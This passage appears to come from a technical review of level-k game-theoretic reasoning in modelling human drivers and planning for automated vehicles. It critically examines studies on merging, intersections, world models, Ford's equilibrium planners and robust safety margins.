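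With ten parameters adjusted for each vehicle, the two versions fitted the recordings about equally well. Their average position errors were 1.00 metres for the equilibrium version and 1.03 metres for the level-1 version. The researchers then predicted each vehicle's movement from its starting position and speed, its route and the average parameters of other drivers who had made the same kind of movement. The errors rose to 7.45 and 7.78 metres. The equilibrium version's error was 0.47 metres lower for vehicles with another vehicle nearby, but only 0.07 metres lower for the rest.

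That pattern suggests that drivers expect others to respond to them, whereas a level-1 driver does not. However, the advantage is only about 6% among interacting vehicles, and the comparison included no driver above level 1. The advantage also appeared only in prediction, because with ten free parameters either theory could fit past behaviour.

One of those parameters was the delay before a driver responds to another car. Khakpour and colleagues found that including it improved the fit for the drivers whose data they had used to estimate it. But predictions for new drivers got worse when they used the average delay, so they left the parameter out.

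Recordings can also leave the most important parameter undetermined. In the Washington model, one weight controls how strongly a driver avoids a predicted conflict. Crossing cars in the recordings stayed so far apart that changing this weight had almost no effect on the fit. Khakpour and colleagues then simulated 93 much tighter encounters. Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 cut the share ending in collision from 48% to 12%, and adding a much stiffer penalty for contact eliminated the rest. A model can therefore reproduce everyday traffic well even though its behaviour in an emergency depends on weights and penalties that the engineer chose.

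### Has anyone measured a driver's level?

Existing estimates of drivers' levels are indirect. In a 2021 study of merging, Tian and colleagues inferred levels and reward functions together from 30 recorded encounters, then tried to reproduce 15 others. Their model correctly reproduced the decision to yield or go 93% of the time. A version in which everyone used one step of reasoning was correct 73% of the time, and one with fixed leader and follower roles was correct 60% of the time. The gap between 93% and 73% is about three of the 15 encounters.

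The method assumes that a driver's level stays constant throughout an encounter, but Tian and colleagues saw signs in the recordings that drivers sometimes compete for dominance at first and then settle into their roles.

Levels are easier to identify in the laboratory, where researchers can design a game in which each level produces a different choice. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes one such game, the 11–20 game of Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, so 19 indicates one step of reasoning, 18 indicates two, and so on. At a crossing, drivers at different levels can make the same choice. In the Go/Yield example with a pushy level 0, drivers at levels 0 and 2 both go.

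No driving-simulator study appears to have measured drivers' levels directly. The closest experiments involve pedestrians and had other aims. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends the quantal cognitive hierarchy to an automated car that meets a pedestrian. The car gave way in 75% of simulated encounters, compared with 51% for human drivers in virtual reality. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a real vehicle, but explains people's behaviour with the game Sequential Chicken instead of levels.

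Researchers could measure drivers' beliefs directly by pausing a driving simulator as two cars approach a crossing and asking the participant how likely the other car is to stop. A level-2 driver should be confident that it will. Asking the same people at several junctions and on the highway would show whether a driver reasons at a stable level.

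## Reasoning levels in learned driving policies, from merging to world models

Engineers can use reasoning levels even though nobody has measured one in a driver. A car that learns by trial and error needs other cars to practise with, and if they all behave alike, it may learn tactics that work only on them. Training each level against the one below produces several kinds of driver for the car to practise with. Since 2020, researchers have increasingly used levels to train the automated car or plan its moves, as well as to describe the people around it.

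### Practice partners for merging

*Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) simulates a city traffic jam with gaps of 1 to 6 metres between cars. A stopped car blocks one lane, so the ego vehicle has to merge into the next. Every half second it chooses a target speed (0, 3 or 5 m/s) and whether to stay in its lane or change. A standard car-following formula sets its acceleration, including braking for the car ahead, so the vehicle mainly has to learn when to change lanes.

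The level-0 drivers follow rules with randomised settings, including the probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, of giving way to a merging car. The level-1 driver learns to merge among them. The level-2 driver learns to keep its lane while level-0 and level-1 drivers try to merge into it. The level-3 driver learns to merge when the lane-keepers are at levels 0 and 2, and training continues this way up to level 5. Each driver meets a mixture of all the lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy, but the odd levels merge and the even levels keep their lane.

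Level 1 is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it shows what a car learns without the higher levels. Bouton and colleagues tested each policy in traffic of every level, with 50 cars and 500 runs per combination. A run succeeded if the car merged and stayed in its new lane for five seconds, and timed out if the car was still in its old lane after 40 seconds.

Drivers at levels 1, 3 and 5 succeeded in more than 90% of runs, whatever the traffic, and had fewer collisions and time-outs than the rule-based level-0 driver. Levels 3 and 5 did better than level 1 among higher-level drivers, including kinds they had not met in training, but level 5 was hardly better than level 3. The advantage over level 1 may come partly from extra practice. The level-3 driver's network is the level-1 network with further training, and Bouton and colleagues do not report giving level 1 a second round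 of training among level-0 cars.

All the learned policies still crashed in more than 2% of runs. The reward function helps explain why. Passing the stopped car earns 1 point, a collision loses 1 point, and speed and lane count for much less. If waiting is worth about nothing, pushing in has a higher expected reward whenever it is more likely to succeed than to end in a crash. The first Michigan highway simulator penalised violations far more heavily. Bouton and colleagues suggest improving the reward function and adding an emergency braking system.

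### Choosing a level instead of an action

Köprülü and Yıldız train their merging car in two stages. They first train drivers at levels 1, 2 and 3 in the usual way, then train another network to pick one of these drivers every half second. The chosen driver decides whether to accelerate, brake or merge. The selecting network learns in traffic with random mixtures of level 0 to 3 drivers.

This car chooses a level from what it can currently see: its own speed and lane, the distance to the end of the merging area, and the distance and relative speed of three nearby cars. Unlike a car that estimates other drivers' levels, it keeps no record of what anyone has done, so it needs no separate estimate for each car in heavy traffic.

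Levels also have a different meaning for the "dynamic" driver, which treats them as three driving policies to choose from. It has no belief about the other drivers' levels and uses the level-2 policy whenever it expects that policy to earn the highest reward.

Köprülü and Yıldız tested all the drivers in a simulated merge modelled on Interstate 80, where the surrounding cars react to what happens. Each figure in the table comes from 1,050 runs with 4 to 28 cars.

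| Surrounding traffic | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level below | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% | – |
| Same kind of driver | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.5% |

Drivers with fixed levels crash least in the traffic they trained in. The level-1 driver is the extreme case, with 390 collisions in mixed traffic. It hit the car ahead in about 350 of them and hit a car while merging in the other 40. It had trained only among level-0 cars, so it may have learned to rely on level-0 habits that the other levels do not share.

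The dynamic driver crashed only 16 times in the same mixed traffic, but it was the only one that had trained in such traffic. Its low collision rate may come mostly from that training rather than from choosing between levels. A fairer comparison would include a driver trained in the same traffic to choose ordinary actions directly, but Köprülü and Yıldız did not test one.

Köprülü and Yıldız also describe the dynamic driver's behaviour as more realistic, but they did not compare the simulated drivers' decisions with those of the people recorded on Interstate 80. They used the recordings for the road layout and typical speeds and gaps. A crash rate of one in every 66 runs would still be extremely high for real merging.

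### Driving styles in CHARMS

In CHARMS, Wang and colleagues made the level-1 driver's reward a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1:

- Safety is the time until a collision divided by three seconds, up to a maximum of 1. For a lane change, half the score depends on the car ahead in the new lane and half on the car behind.
- Efficiency rises with speed.
- Comfort is 1 if the driver repeats its last action and 0 otherwise.

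A weakness of the safety score is that a driver who changes lanes with a clear road ahead gets half the maximum even if the car behind is about to hit them.

The level-2 driver's reward is

R₂ = E × (a × safety + b × efficiency + c × comfort) + O × others.

The last term measures how a move affects the cars behind in the present lane and the target lane. It sums the changes in those cars' accelerations, as given by a standard formula, with each change limited to between −3 and 3 m/s². If a driver moves out of the way of a faster car, letting it accelerate by 2 m/s² more, but reduces the acceleration of a car in the next lane by 1.5 m/s², the term is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

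The weights E and O depend on the driver's social value orientation, a term from psychology for how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. Wang and colleagues defined the eight kinds of level-2 driver by combining four orientations (competitive, egoistic, prosocial and altruistic) with a preference for either safety or efficiency.

To adjust these drivers to human examples, Wang and colleagues translated the highD recordings into the simulator's five actions. Accelerating while changing lanes counts as two actions, so they split the label between the two according to how strong each movement was. They also reduced the number of examples in which people simply stayed in their lane, since a network could otherwise score well by copying only that behaviour.

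In the safety test, they used the efficient and egoistic driver among simulated cars that reacted by the standard car-following formula.

| Driver | Collision rate | Less than 3 s from a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from people only | 2.2% | 37.1% | 28.9 m/s |
| Earlier level-k model, no human examples | 2.3% | 48.7% | 32.2 m/s |
| CHARMS | 0.4% | 6.8% | 29.4 m/s |

The earlier level-k driver was faster, which may explain some of its crashes, but the driver trained to copy people was slightly slower than CHARMS and crashed about five times as often. Combining trial and error with human examples therefore seems to work better than either method alone. The test does not show whether the second level contributed, but researchers could check by adjusting a level-1 driver using the same human examples and comparing it with CHARMS.

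A collision rate of 0.4% in 20-second runs means about one crash per 83 minutes of driving. The results for comfort are less reliable than those for safety. Wang and colleagues report a harsh acceleration rate of 0.7% when they compare CHARMS with other models, but 18.6% for the efficient and egoistic style when they compare the eight styles in the same environment.

The styles also overlap in speed. Within each orientation, the efficient driver was faster than the safe one, but only by 0.1 m/s for the prosocial drivers. The safe and competitive driver was faster than the efficient and altruistic one.

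### Making traffic for other cars to face

CHARMS can also drive the surrounding traffic in tests of another car. An engineer controls the mix of drivers with two numbers. The first, τ, sets the shares of the four orientations by a Poisson distribution, and the second divides drivers between the safe and efficient styles. In an invented example, the orientations are numbered from 0 (competitive) to 3 (altruistic) and τ is 1. The shares, rescaled to add up to 100%, are then 37.5% competitive, 37.5% egoistic, about 19% prosocial and about 6% altruistic. A larger τ would produce more altruistic drivers.

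Wang and colleagues put a test car that followed the standard formula into five kinds of traffic. Among CHARMS drivers, it was less than three seconds from a collision 1.2% of the time, which never happened in the other four kinds. In one scene, a car moving into the middle lane had to abandon the manoeuvre when another car cut across towards the left lane. But CHARMS traffic was not more demanding by every measure, since the test car accelerated harshly less often than it did among drivers copied from people or the earlier level-k drivers.

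Wang and colleagues also compared the simulated traffic with the highD recordings. CHARMS came closest to the recorded car-following speeds and lane-change gaps. This is useful for a test environment, although CHARMS had learned from highD and should resemble it. A simulator can also reproduce the overall spread of speeds and gaps but be wrong about who gives way to whom.

### Tree search at unsignalised intersections

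*Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses level-k reasoning to coordinate automated cars at a crossing, not to describe human drivers. Its planner searches for a good plan at every step and needs no training. The planner has the strongest reported results among recent level-k planners for unsignalised intersections.

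The planner repeats four steps:

1. It computes a cautious level-0 path for every car, assuming that the other cars will hold their speed. No car actually drives at level 0.
2. It assigns each car to level 1 or 2, depending on how close the car is to a conflict, how dense the traffic is and how the paths cross.
3. Level-1 cars plan around the cautious paths, and level-2 cars plan around what the level-1 cars will do.
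4. Each car carries out the first action of its plan.

With 15 combinations of acceleration and steering and a plan of nine steps, a car has about 38 billion possible plans. Monte Carlo tree search tries a small sample of them and concentrates on the promising ones. At each point in the plan, it next tries the action with the highest value of

Q/N + c√(ln M / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried that action, Q is the total reward from those attempts, and M is the number of times it has reached that point. The first part is the average reward, and the second favours actions that it has rarely tried.

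Suppose c is 1 and the search has reached a point 100 times. An action with an average reward of 0.6 over 50 attempts scores about 0.90. An action with an average reward of 0.3 over five attempts scores about 1.26, so the search tries the second action next in case its early results were unlucky. The planner discards any action that would leave the road, break the speed limit or make two cars overlap, which removes about 70% of the actions before the search evaluates them.

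In the harder of two test scenes, eight cars reach a crossing together, and four turn left while four go straight on.

| Planner | Collisions | Arrivals | Travel time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | 47.8% | 34.7% | 14.3 s | 72 ms |
| Nash equilibrium | 35.2% | 53.1% | 13.8 s | 89 ms |
| Plain tree search | 21.6% | 65.1% | 13.2 s | 117 ms |
| Level-k tree search | 0% | 95.3% | 9.8 s | 61 ms |

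With four cars all turning left, the level-k planner again had no collisions, while the other planners had collision rates between 10.7% and 18.2%. Lin and colleagues mention ten trials for that scene but not how many runs each included. If each trial was a single run, a planner that crashed one time in four would have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a collision.

Lin and colleagues attribute the safety to caution that each level inherits from the one below, but level-k reasoning does not guarantee this. In the Go/Yield example, if level 0 yields, the best response at level 1 is to go. The planner also throws out overlapping paths, and this rule may be what prevents the collisions. The comparison does not include a version with this rule but no levels, which would show how much the levels add.

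All the cars in these tests are simulated, and each one knows exactly where the others are. They also all use the same planner, so the results show how well automated cars could coordinate with one another. In the thesis *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Lin (2026) adds simulated human drivers with different styles. The collision rate stayed below 2% when half of the cars were automated. The simulated human drivers follow an extended version of the standard car-following formula, so they can react to an automated car, but the test does not show how real people would respond.

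Two other recent planners do more to characterise the other driver. The planner in Li, Jia and colleagues' *Uncontrolled intersections decision-making method for intelligent driving vehicles based on Level-K* (2025) uses the cars' predicted paths to assign their initial levels, then makes decisions in sequence. *A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model* (2026) combines level-k reasoning with tree search for left turns and estimates other drivers' social styles as they approach. The styles are based on recorded traffic, but the reported tests of the planner are simulations.

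### Levels inside a world model

The planners described so far start from the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Newer systems can plan from camera images using a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will unfold. Most of these systems treat other road users as part of the predicted scene. *ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives other road users their own action model, so the system can represent a driver who slows down because the ego vehicle is pulling out.

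ReWAM works as follows:

1. The world model receives four recent images from the front camera and a written navigation instruction. It produces a compact description of how the scene is likely to develop.
2. Using this description, one action model proposes a path for the ego vehicle over the next four seconds. A second action model does the same for each of up to ten other road users within 80 metres.
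3. At each further level, both models receive the paths that everyone else had at the level below, and they propose new paths in response.
4. After the last level, the ego vehicle's path becomes its plan.

Ma and colleagues reused the world model from an earlier system, DriveLaW, unchanged. They trained only the action models and the parts that connect them, and tried one to five levels. They do not define a level-0 driver, so it is unclear what the first level responds to.

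### Learning responses from recorded drivers

ReWAM has no reward function for driving. It learns from recorded paths with a method called flow matching. During training, the computer takes a recorded path x₀, some random noise ε and a random number r between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

x = (1 − r)x₀ + rε.

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to estimate ε − x₀, the direction from the recorded path to the noise. To produce a new path, it starts with pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps. For example, if one coordinate of the recorded path is 10, the noise is 2 and r is 0.25, the mixture is 8 and the direction is −8. Subtracting a quarter of the direction from the mixture gives 8 − 0.25 × (−8) = 10, the recorded value.

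The action models learn this for each road user, given the others' paths at the level below. Each road user's target is the same recorded path at every level, so the levels in ReWAM work more like successive drafts, in which each road user's path takes account of the others' previous drafts. They do not disagree as the levels in the Go/Yield example do.

Ma and colleagues justify this by assuming that every recorded driver was making a best response to all the others, as in a Nash equilibrium. ReWAM therefore keeps the step-by-step calculation of level-k reasoning but drops the assumption that people are often wrong about one another.

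*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025) also uses levels to approach an equilibrium, but it applies them within each training step, where every learner updates its policy in response to the others' updated policies. They tested the method on the video game StarCraft II and simulated robots, not on cars.

### What the levels add to ReWAM

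Ma and colleagues tested ReWAM on about 12,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. Each plan's score, out of 100, combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. ReWAM scored 90.6, and DriveLaW, which has neither the levels nor the separate model of other road users, scored 89.1. The best competing system scored 90.4.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| DriveLaW | 89.1 |
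| ReWAM, 1 level | 90.03 |
| ReWAM, 2 levels | 90.48 |
| ReWAM, 3 levels | 90.55 |
| ReWAM, 4 levels | 90.64 |
| ReWAM, 5 levels | 90.64 |

The one-level version achieves about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point gain. Going from one level to four adds another 0.6 points, mostly at the second level. Those 0.6 points may not all come from deeper reasoning, because Ma and colleagues made the deeper versions by training the one-level version further.

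They also sorted the scenes by how strongly the road users affected one another. The last column of the table multiplies each group's gain by its share of the scenes to give its contribution to the overall gain.

| Interaction | Share of scenes | DriveLaW | ReWAM | Gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 88.40 | 89.92 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Weak | 15.2% | 89.76 | 90.89 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
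| Medium | 15.2% | 91.73 | 92.33 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 10.6% | 90.50 | 92.43 | 1.93 | 0.20 |
| Critical | 4.6% | 84.13 | 88.72 | 4.59 | 0.21 |

The gain of 4.59 points in critical scenes is the best evidence that modelling other drivers' responses helps. In those 553 scenes, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 94.2 to 96.9, and the car also made more progress, so it did not become safer just by holding back. But more than half of the overall gain comes from scenes with no interaction, where there is little to reason about. Something else must account for much of that part, perhaps the additional training or the larger network. The gain is also smallest in the medium group, so it does not rise steadily with interaction.

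The system also received the other road users' current positions from the dataset's labels, whereas a real car would have to work them out from its sensors.

A more basic limit is that the other road users in NAVSIM, like those in the merging test on US Highway 101, follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. NAVSIM can therefore show that ReWAM plans well around what people did, but not that people would respond to its plans as it predicts.

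## Ford's objection: detailed paths and the prevention of accidents

Dai and colleagues gave level-k reasoning only a few lines in the literature review of their 2020 paper. They called its results interesting but wrote that it was "not obvious" how the approach could plan detailed paths or prevent occasional accidents. They raised this doubt without testing a level-k planner.

It cites three papers from the Michigan group: the first highway model, by Oyler and colleagues (2016), the 2018 roundabout study, and the 2019 study of uncontrolled intersections by Li and colleagues. The last is an odd choice, because its main model uses leader-follower roles, and it uses level-k reasoning only as an alternative model to test the main one. The larger intersection model of 2019 is not cited.

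Ford's objection combines two problems. Planning a detailed path is mostly a computational problem, but preventing accidents also depends on whether the planner correctly predicts what other drivers will do.

### Can level-k reasoning plan a detailed path?

Dai and colleagues use "micro path planning" to mean giving an automated car precise instructions several times a second. They chose time steps close to human reaction time and short enough for smooth, safe motion. They made the plan long enough to allow anticipation. The table compares their choices with the intersection model of Tian and colleagues.

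| | Level-k intersection model | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | 0.25 s | 0.1 to 0.2 s |
| Look-ahead | 1 s | about 10 s |
| Choices at each step | six fixed actions | any acceleration and steering angle |

The steps are similar in length, but the other two differences matter more. When the level-k car turns, its heading changes by 11.25 degrees in a quarter-second step, and it cannot turn more gently. Ford's cars can steer by any amount, and their reward function penalises sudden changes in steering and acceleration.

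A one-second plan is also too short at high speed. A car travelling at 31 m/s (112 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 6.2 seconds and 96 metres to stop. If it planned only one second ahead, it would not respond to a blocked lane until it was about 31 metres away.

The level-k intersection model cannot simply use longer plans, because it compares every possible sequence of actions. Four steps give 1,296 sequences, but 40 would give 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹. This limit comes from the search method, not from level-k reasoning. Once a level-k driver has predicted the other cars' paths, finding its best response is an ordinary optimisation problem, which engineers can solve without listing every sequence. Ford's planner solves problems of this kind, with 80 adjustable numbers for each car.

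Eganov's (2025) Auburn University thesis, *A Cognitive Hierarchical Framework for Multivehicle Collision-Free Traffic Management of Unregulated Intersections*, combined the two methods. Level-k reasoning predicts the other car's path, and an optimiser then plans the car's own motion from a continuous range of controls, under a constraint that keeps its path clear of the predicted one. In simulations of two cars reaching a crossroads at the same time, this produced feasible, collision-free paths both with and without an estimator that let one car change its depth of reasoning.

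This answers the first half of Ford's objection in principle. ReWAM proposes four-second paths at every level, which is further evidence that reasoning in levels does not require a short list of crude actions. But the constraint in Eganov's planner only keeps the car away from the other car's predicted position, so it cannot by itself answer the second half.

Dai and colleagues were also concerned that a planner trained by trial and error, as the level-k highway drivers were, may do badly in traffic unlike that in which it was trained. Ford's method instead solves each situation as it arises. A level-k planner can do this too, as the intersection model did before Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to copy its decisions.

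### Why a collision penalty is not enough

Most level-k planners subtract points from the reward for a collision. If going scores 17 points more than waiting, and a collision loses 1,000, a planner that weighs outcomes by their probability will go whenever it estimates the chance of a collision to be below about 1.7%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers that limit to 0.17%, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

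A prohibition, which engineers call a hard constraint, removes every plan with a predicted collision before the planner compares rewards. This prevents the planner from trading safety for speed, but it depends on the prediction as much as a penalty does. If two level-2 drivers met at a crossing and each expected the other to brake, both would go, whether collisions were prohibited or only penalised.

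Li and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their 2019 study of crossing, overtaking and merging, warning that level-k rules can lead to poor decisions when they assume the wrong level for the other driver. They rejected the remedy of preparing for the worst the other driver could do, because it treats that driver as an opponent who wants to cause harm instead of a person with their own aims, and can make the car too cautious.

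They chose a limit on probability instead. Their planner follows the possible states of the traffic forward and adds up the probability of entering an unsafe one. Once a possible future becomes unsafe, the planner stops following it, so it counts each failure only once. If the probability of first entering an unsafe state is 0.4% in the first second, 0.3% in the second and 0.2% in the third, the total is 0.9%, and the plan meets a 1% limit.

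That limit applies to each plan, and the car makes a new plan every second. If ten plans in a row each had all their permitted risk in the first second, the total risk could approach 10%. The calculation also holds only if the other driver fits one of the level-k models.

### Ford's risk premium

Dai and colleagues first add a "risk premium" to the reward, a penalty for coming close to another car that applies before the two touch. In real traffic, small errors and random events make it hard to predict exactly where each car will be. If the reward already penalises drivers for getting close, the exact form of this uncertainty matters less, so the planner can treat the traffic as predictable. This makes the game much easier to solve.

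In Ford's main experiment, a car earns one point per step for driving at the speed limit. By the paper's formula, it loses about 0.1 points per step when another car is in the same lane and their centres are 20 metres apart, about 1 point at 15 metres and 7 points at 10 metres. Cars driving side by side in the middle of their own lanes lose almost nothing.

The level-k intersection model uses a simpler version of the same idea by penalising overlaps between separation zones before the cars touch. But its penalty is the same for a slight overlap as for a deep one. Ford's penalty rises smoothly, so an optimiser can use it to find small changes that would make a path safer.

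The risk premium is still a penalty. Dai and colleagues accept that only evidence can show whether their simpler planner avoids accidents, and they say early applications were encouraging. Their objection to level-k reasoning therefore applies to some extent to their own method.

### betaNash: best responses until nobody wants to change

Ford's more demanding planner, betaNash, looks for a Nash equilibrium:

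1. Give every car a starting plan, such as no acceleration and no steering.
2. Take one car and hold the other cars' plans fixed. Find the sequence of accelerations and steering angles that gives this car the highest total reward.
3. Do the same for each of the other cars, using the latest plans.
4. Repeat until no car can improve its plan by changing it alone.

Level-k reasoning also repeats best responses. Dai and colleagues mention a version of betaNash in which all the cars reply at once to the plans from the previous round. If the starting plans follow the level-0 rule, the first round gives every car's level-1 plan, the second its level-2 plan, and so on. A level-k modeller stops after a few rounds and treats the result as the behaviour of a person with limited foresight, whereas betaNash continues until the plans agree. Dai and colleagues compare its rounds to a negotiation.

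The rounds do not always reach agreement. In the Go/Yield example, suppose both cars initially plan to go. If they reply at the same time, both keep switching between yielding and going forever. If they take turns, the first car to reply yields, the second keeps going, and the plans settle at once. If both had initially planned to yield, the first car to reply would have gone. The order of the calculation and the starting plans therefore determine which car has priority, although neither has anything to do with the road.

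Dai and colleagues note that repeated best responses converge in supermodular games, where the more one player does of something, the more the others gain from doing more of it too. They say their own driving game is unlikely to be supermodular, so they cannot rely on this result.

Even when betaNash converges, it assumes that every driver knows everyone else's reward function and has unlimited capacity to calculate. Dai and colleagues think this may be realistic only if all the cars are automated and a central controller computes the solution. The computation per round also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of cars, so 20 cars would need at least 100 times as much as two.

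### adaptiveSeek: a simpler planner

The second planner, adaptiveSeek, is meant for traffic that includes human drivers. Each car plans for itself and repeats these steps every fraction of a second:

1. For each nearby car, list the paths it might take, such as staying in its lane or completing a lane change.
2. Extend each path one to three seconds into the future, using simple rules.
3. Score each available combination of acceleration and steering. Use the average for progress, but the worst moment for collisions.
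4. Where a nearby car has several possible paths, plan for the most dangerous one.
5. Carry out the best action for one step, then start again.

The planner chooses only two numbers at a time, so it can compare a grid of possible values. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of cars, and cars can enter or leave the scene between steps. The planner does not need other drivers' goals as input, but the paths it checks must include the ones they actually take.

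Ford's more practical planner is close to a level-1 driver, like the decision-tree controller in the first highway simulator, because it projects the other cars' current movements forward without accounting for how their drivers will respond to its plan. It therefore resembles a low level of the hierarchy that Ford's researchers doubted, with finer control, a longer look-ahead and some protection against wrong predictions.

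### Two cars and a barrier

Dai and colleagues tested both planners on a simulated two-lane highway with a barrier blocking one lane. Two cars, one in each lane, approached at 31 m/s. The car in the blocked lane was 80 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, from the barrier. In one scene the car in the open lane was 10 metres further back, and in the other the two cars were level.

| Starting position | Car in the blocked lane | Car in the open lane |
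|---|---|---|
| Blocked-lane car 10 m ahead | speeds up and merges in front | slows down, then catches up |
| Cars level | slows down and merges behind | speeds up and moves aside slightly |

The rewards and starting positions led the cars to merge in front or behind, without either manoeuvre being explicitly programmed. The two planners produced nearly identical paths, but the cars completed the manoeuvre in five to six seconds with betaNash and took at least two seconds longer with adaptiveSeek.

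The experiment shows that Ford's planners can produce smooth, detailed paths at highway speed, but it gives much less evidence that they prevent accidents. It tested only two scenes, with two identical cars using the same method. The paper reports no collision rate and doesn't compare the method with a level-k planner.

Relying on equilibrium also carries a danger. When Dai and colleagues started betaNash from random plans, it occasionally chose the rear merge in the scene where it usually chose the front merge. Either merge is safe if both cars follow it. But if each car ran betaNash separately, the blocked-lane car might settle on the front merge and the other car on the rear merge, and both would then speed up towards the same space. A central controller would avoid this by choosing one solution for both cars, but a human driver would not receive its instructions.

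### Allowing for a wrong prediction

One response to the accident problem already existed when Ford's paper appeared. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019) keeps the level-k predictions but adds a margin for error around each predicted position. Its planner chooses the actions with the best worst-case result within that margin.

One part of the margin covers errors in the simplified model of how the cars move, and the other covers uncertainty about the driver. The planner multiplies the second part by the probability that the driver is an aggressive level-0 driver. Suppose the two parts are 0.5 and 2 metres before this multiplication. The planner initially treats every driver as aggressive, so the margin starts at 2.5 metres. If the probability falls to 25%, the margin shrinks to 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 metre.

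Sankar and Han tested the method in repeated lane changes on a simulated three-lane highway. They compared it with a planner that used no margin and another that always used the full margin.

| Margin | Collision rate | Lane-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 78% |
| Adaptive | 2% | 93% |
| Always full | 1% | 75% |

Allowing for errors made a large difference. With the full margin, at least 24% of the runs ended with neither a lane change nor a collision, and the adaptive margin also avoided much of this hesitation. The paper does not give the number of runs, so the difference between collision rates of 1% and 2% may be due to chance.

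The test suited the adaptive planner because all the surrounding drivers were cautious level-1 drivers, so it was right to reduce the margin. An aggressive driver who briefly seems cautious, perhaps because another car is in the way, would be a harder case. The planner would then reduce its protection when protection mattered most. Sankar and Han did not test such a driver.

Their method also doesn't guarantee safety, since even the planner with the full margin had some collisions. It penalises overlaps instead of forbidding them, and it plans only one second ahead, in two half-second steps. A worst-case plan protects a car only against errors that fit inside the margin and dangers that arise before the plan ends.

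### How far can another car go?

Reachability analysis, which works out every position a car could reach, is a stricter way to set the margin. If a driver can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², the car's possible positions along its lane span 5 metres after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three, assuming the car neither stops nor reaches its top speed in that time. A planner that avoided the whole range would not need to guess the driver's level, but in dense traffic it might never find room to move.

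Mai, Liwang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis*, use a smaller range. They calculate how far disturbances could push each robot off its planned path, and the planner discourages overlaps between the resulting regions. This protects against disturbances up to an assumed size, but not against another driver who chooses a different path.

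The planner imposes a penalty that grows as the regions approach each other. For two robots on a line, whose regions would just touch when they are r metres apart, the penalty at distance d is

e^(−w[(d/r)² − 1]),

where w is a weight. Suppose r is 2 metres. With a weight of 10, the penalty is about 0.01 at 2.4 metres and 37 at 1.6 metres. With a weight of 1, it is about 0.6 and 1.4, so the planner has much less reason to keep its distance. In the researchers' own tuning, collisions occurred with weights of 1 and 5 but not with weights of 10 and 15. They ran 50 trials for each weight, so even a result of no collisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

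Mai and colleagues also prove that their repeated best responses stop after a finite number of changes. The proof requires a potential game, in which a single total falls by exactly as much as any one player saves by changing its own plan. A robot may change its plan only if it saves at least a fixed amount, ε. If the total starts 50 points above its minimum and ε is 0.01, the robots can make at most 5,000 changes. When the changes stop, no robot can save ε or more by changing its plan alone, so the result is very close to a Nash equilibrium.

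This works only if a near miss carries the same penalty for both robots. Ford's barrier experiment appears to meet this condition, since the two cars have the same collision penalty and their other rewards depend only on their own movements. That may explain why betaNash settled there even though the game was probably not supermodular. The condition is less plausible for a lorry and a small car, whose drivers have different amounts to lose. The proof also shows that the planning will end but doesn't guarantee that the resulting paths will be free of collisions.

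### Guarantees without knowing everyone's goals

Ford's worry about common knowledge applies to many equilibrium planners. In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn that a planner designed on the assumption that everyone will follow one particular equilibrium could cause a catastrophe if they do not. Their planner allows for several types of driver, who may differ in temperament (cautious or aggressive) or in intention (going straight or turning left). It computes a path for each type, choosing the plans that work best on average given the probabilities of the other drivers' types.

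An automated car can also use this method to prepare for two possibilities without choosing between them too early. It makes a plan for each possibility. The plans begin with the same moves and separate when the other driver's intention should be clearer. This resembles level estimation, but the drivers in the model also plan for one another's possible types.

The planner no longer requires drivers to know one another's goals, but it does require them to agree on the probabilities. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that everyone has seen the same earlier movements and will draw similar conclusions, but a driver whose view was blocked might draw different ones. The method also assumes that the two drivers in each pair have equal collision costs. Because it treats collision avoidance as a cost, its mathematical results describe the equilibrium and do not guarantee that crashes are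 avoided.

The planner in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) does forbid collisions. It joins short, physically possible movements into longer paths and discards any that collide. For each remaining combination of paths, a second search checks whether any car could do better by changing its own path. Engle and colleagues prove that the method finds the equilibrium that scores best on a goal the designer chooses. At a four-way crossing, changing that goal changed which car went first.

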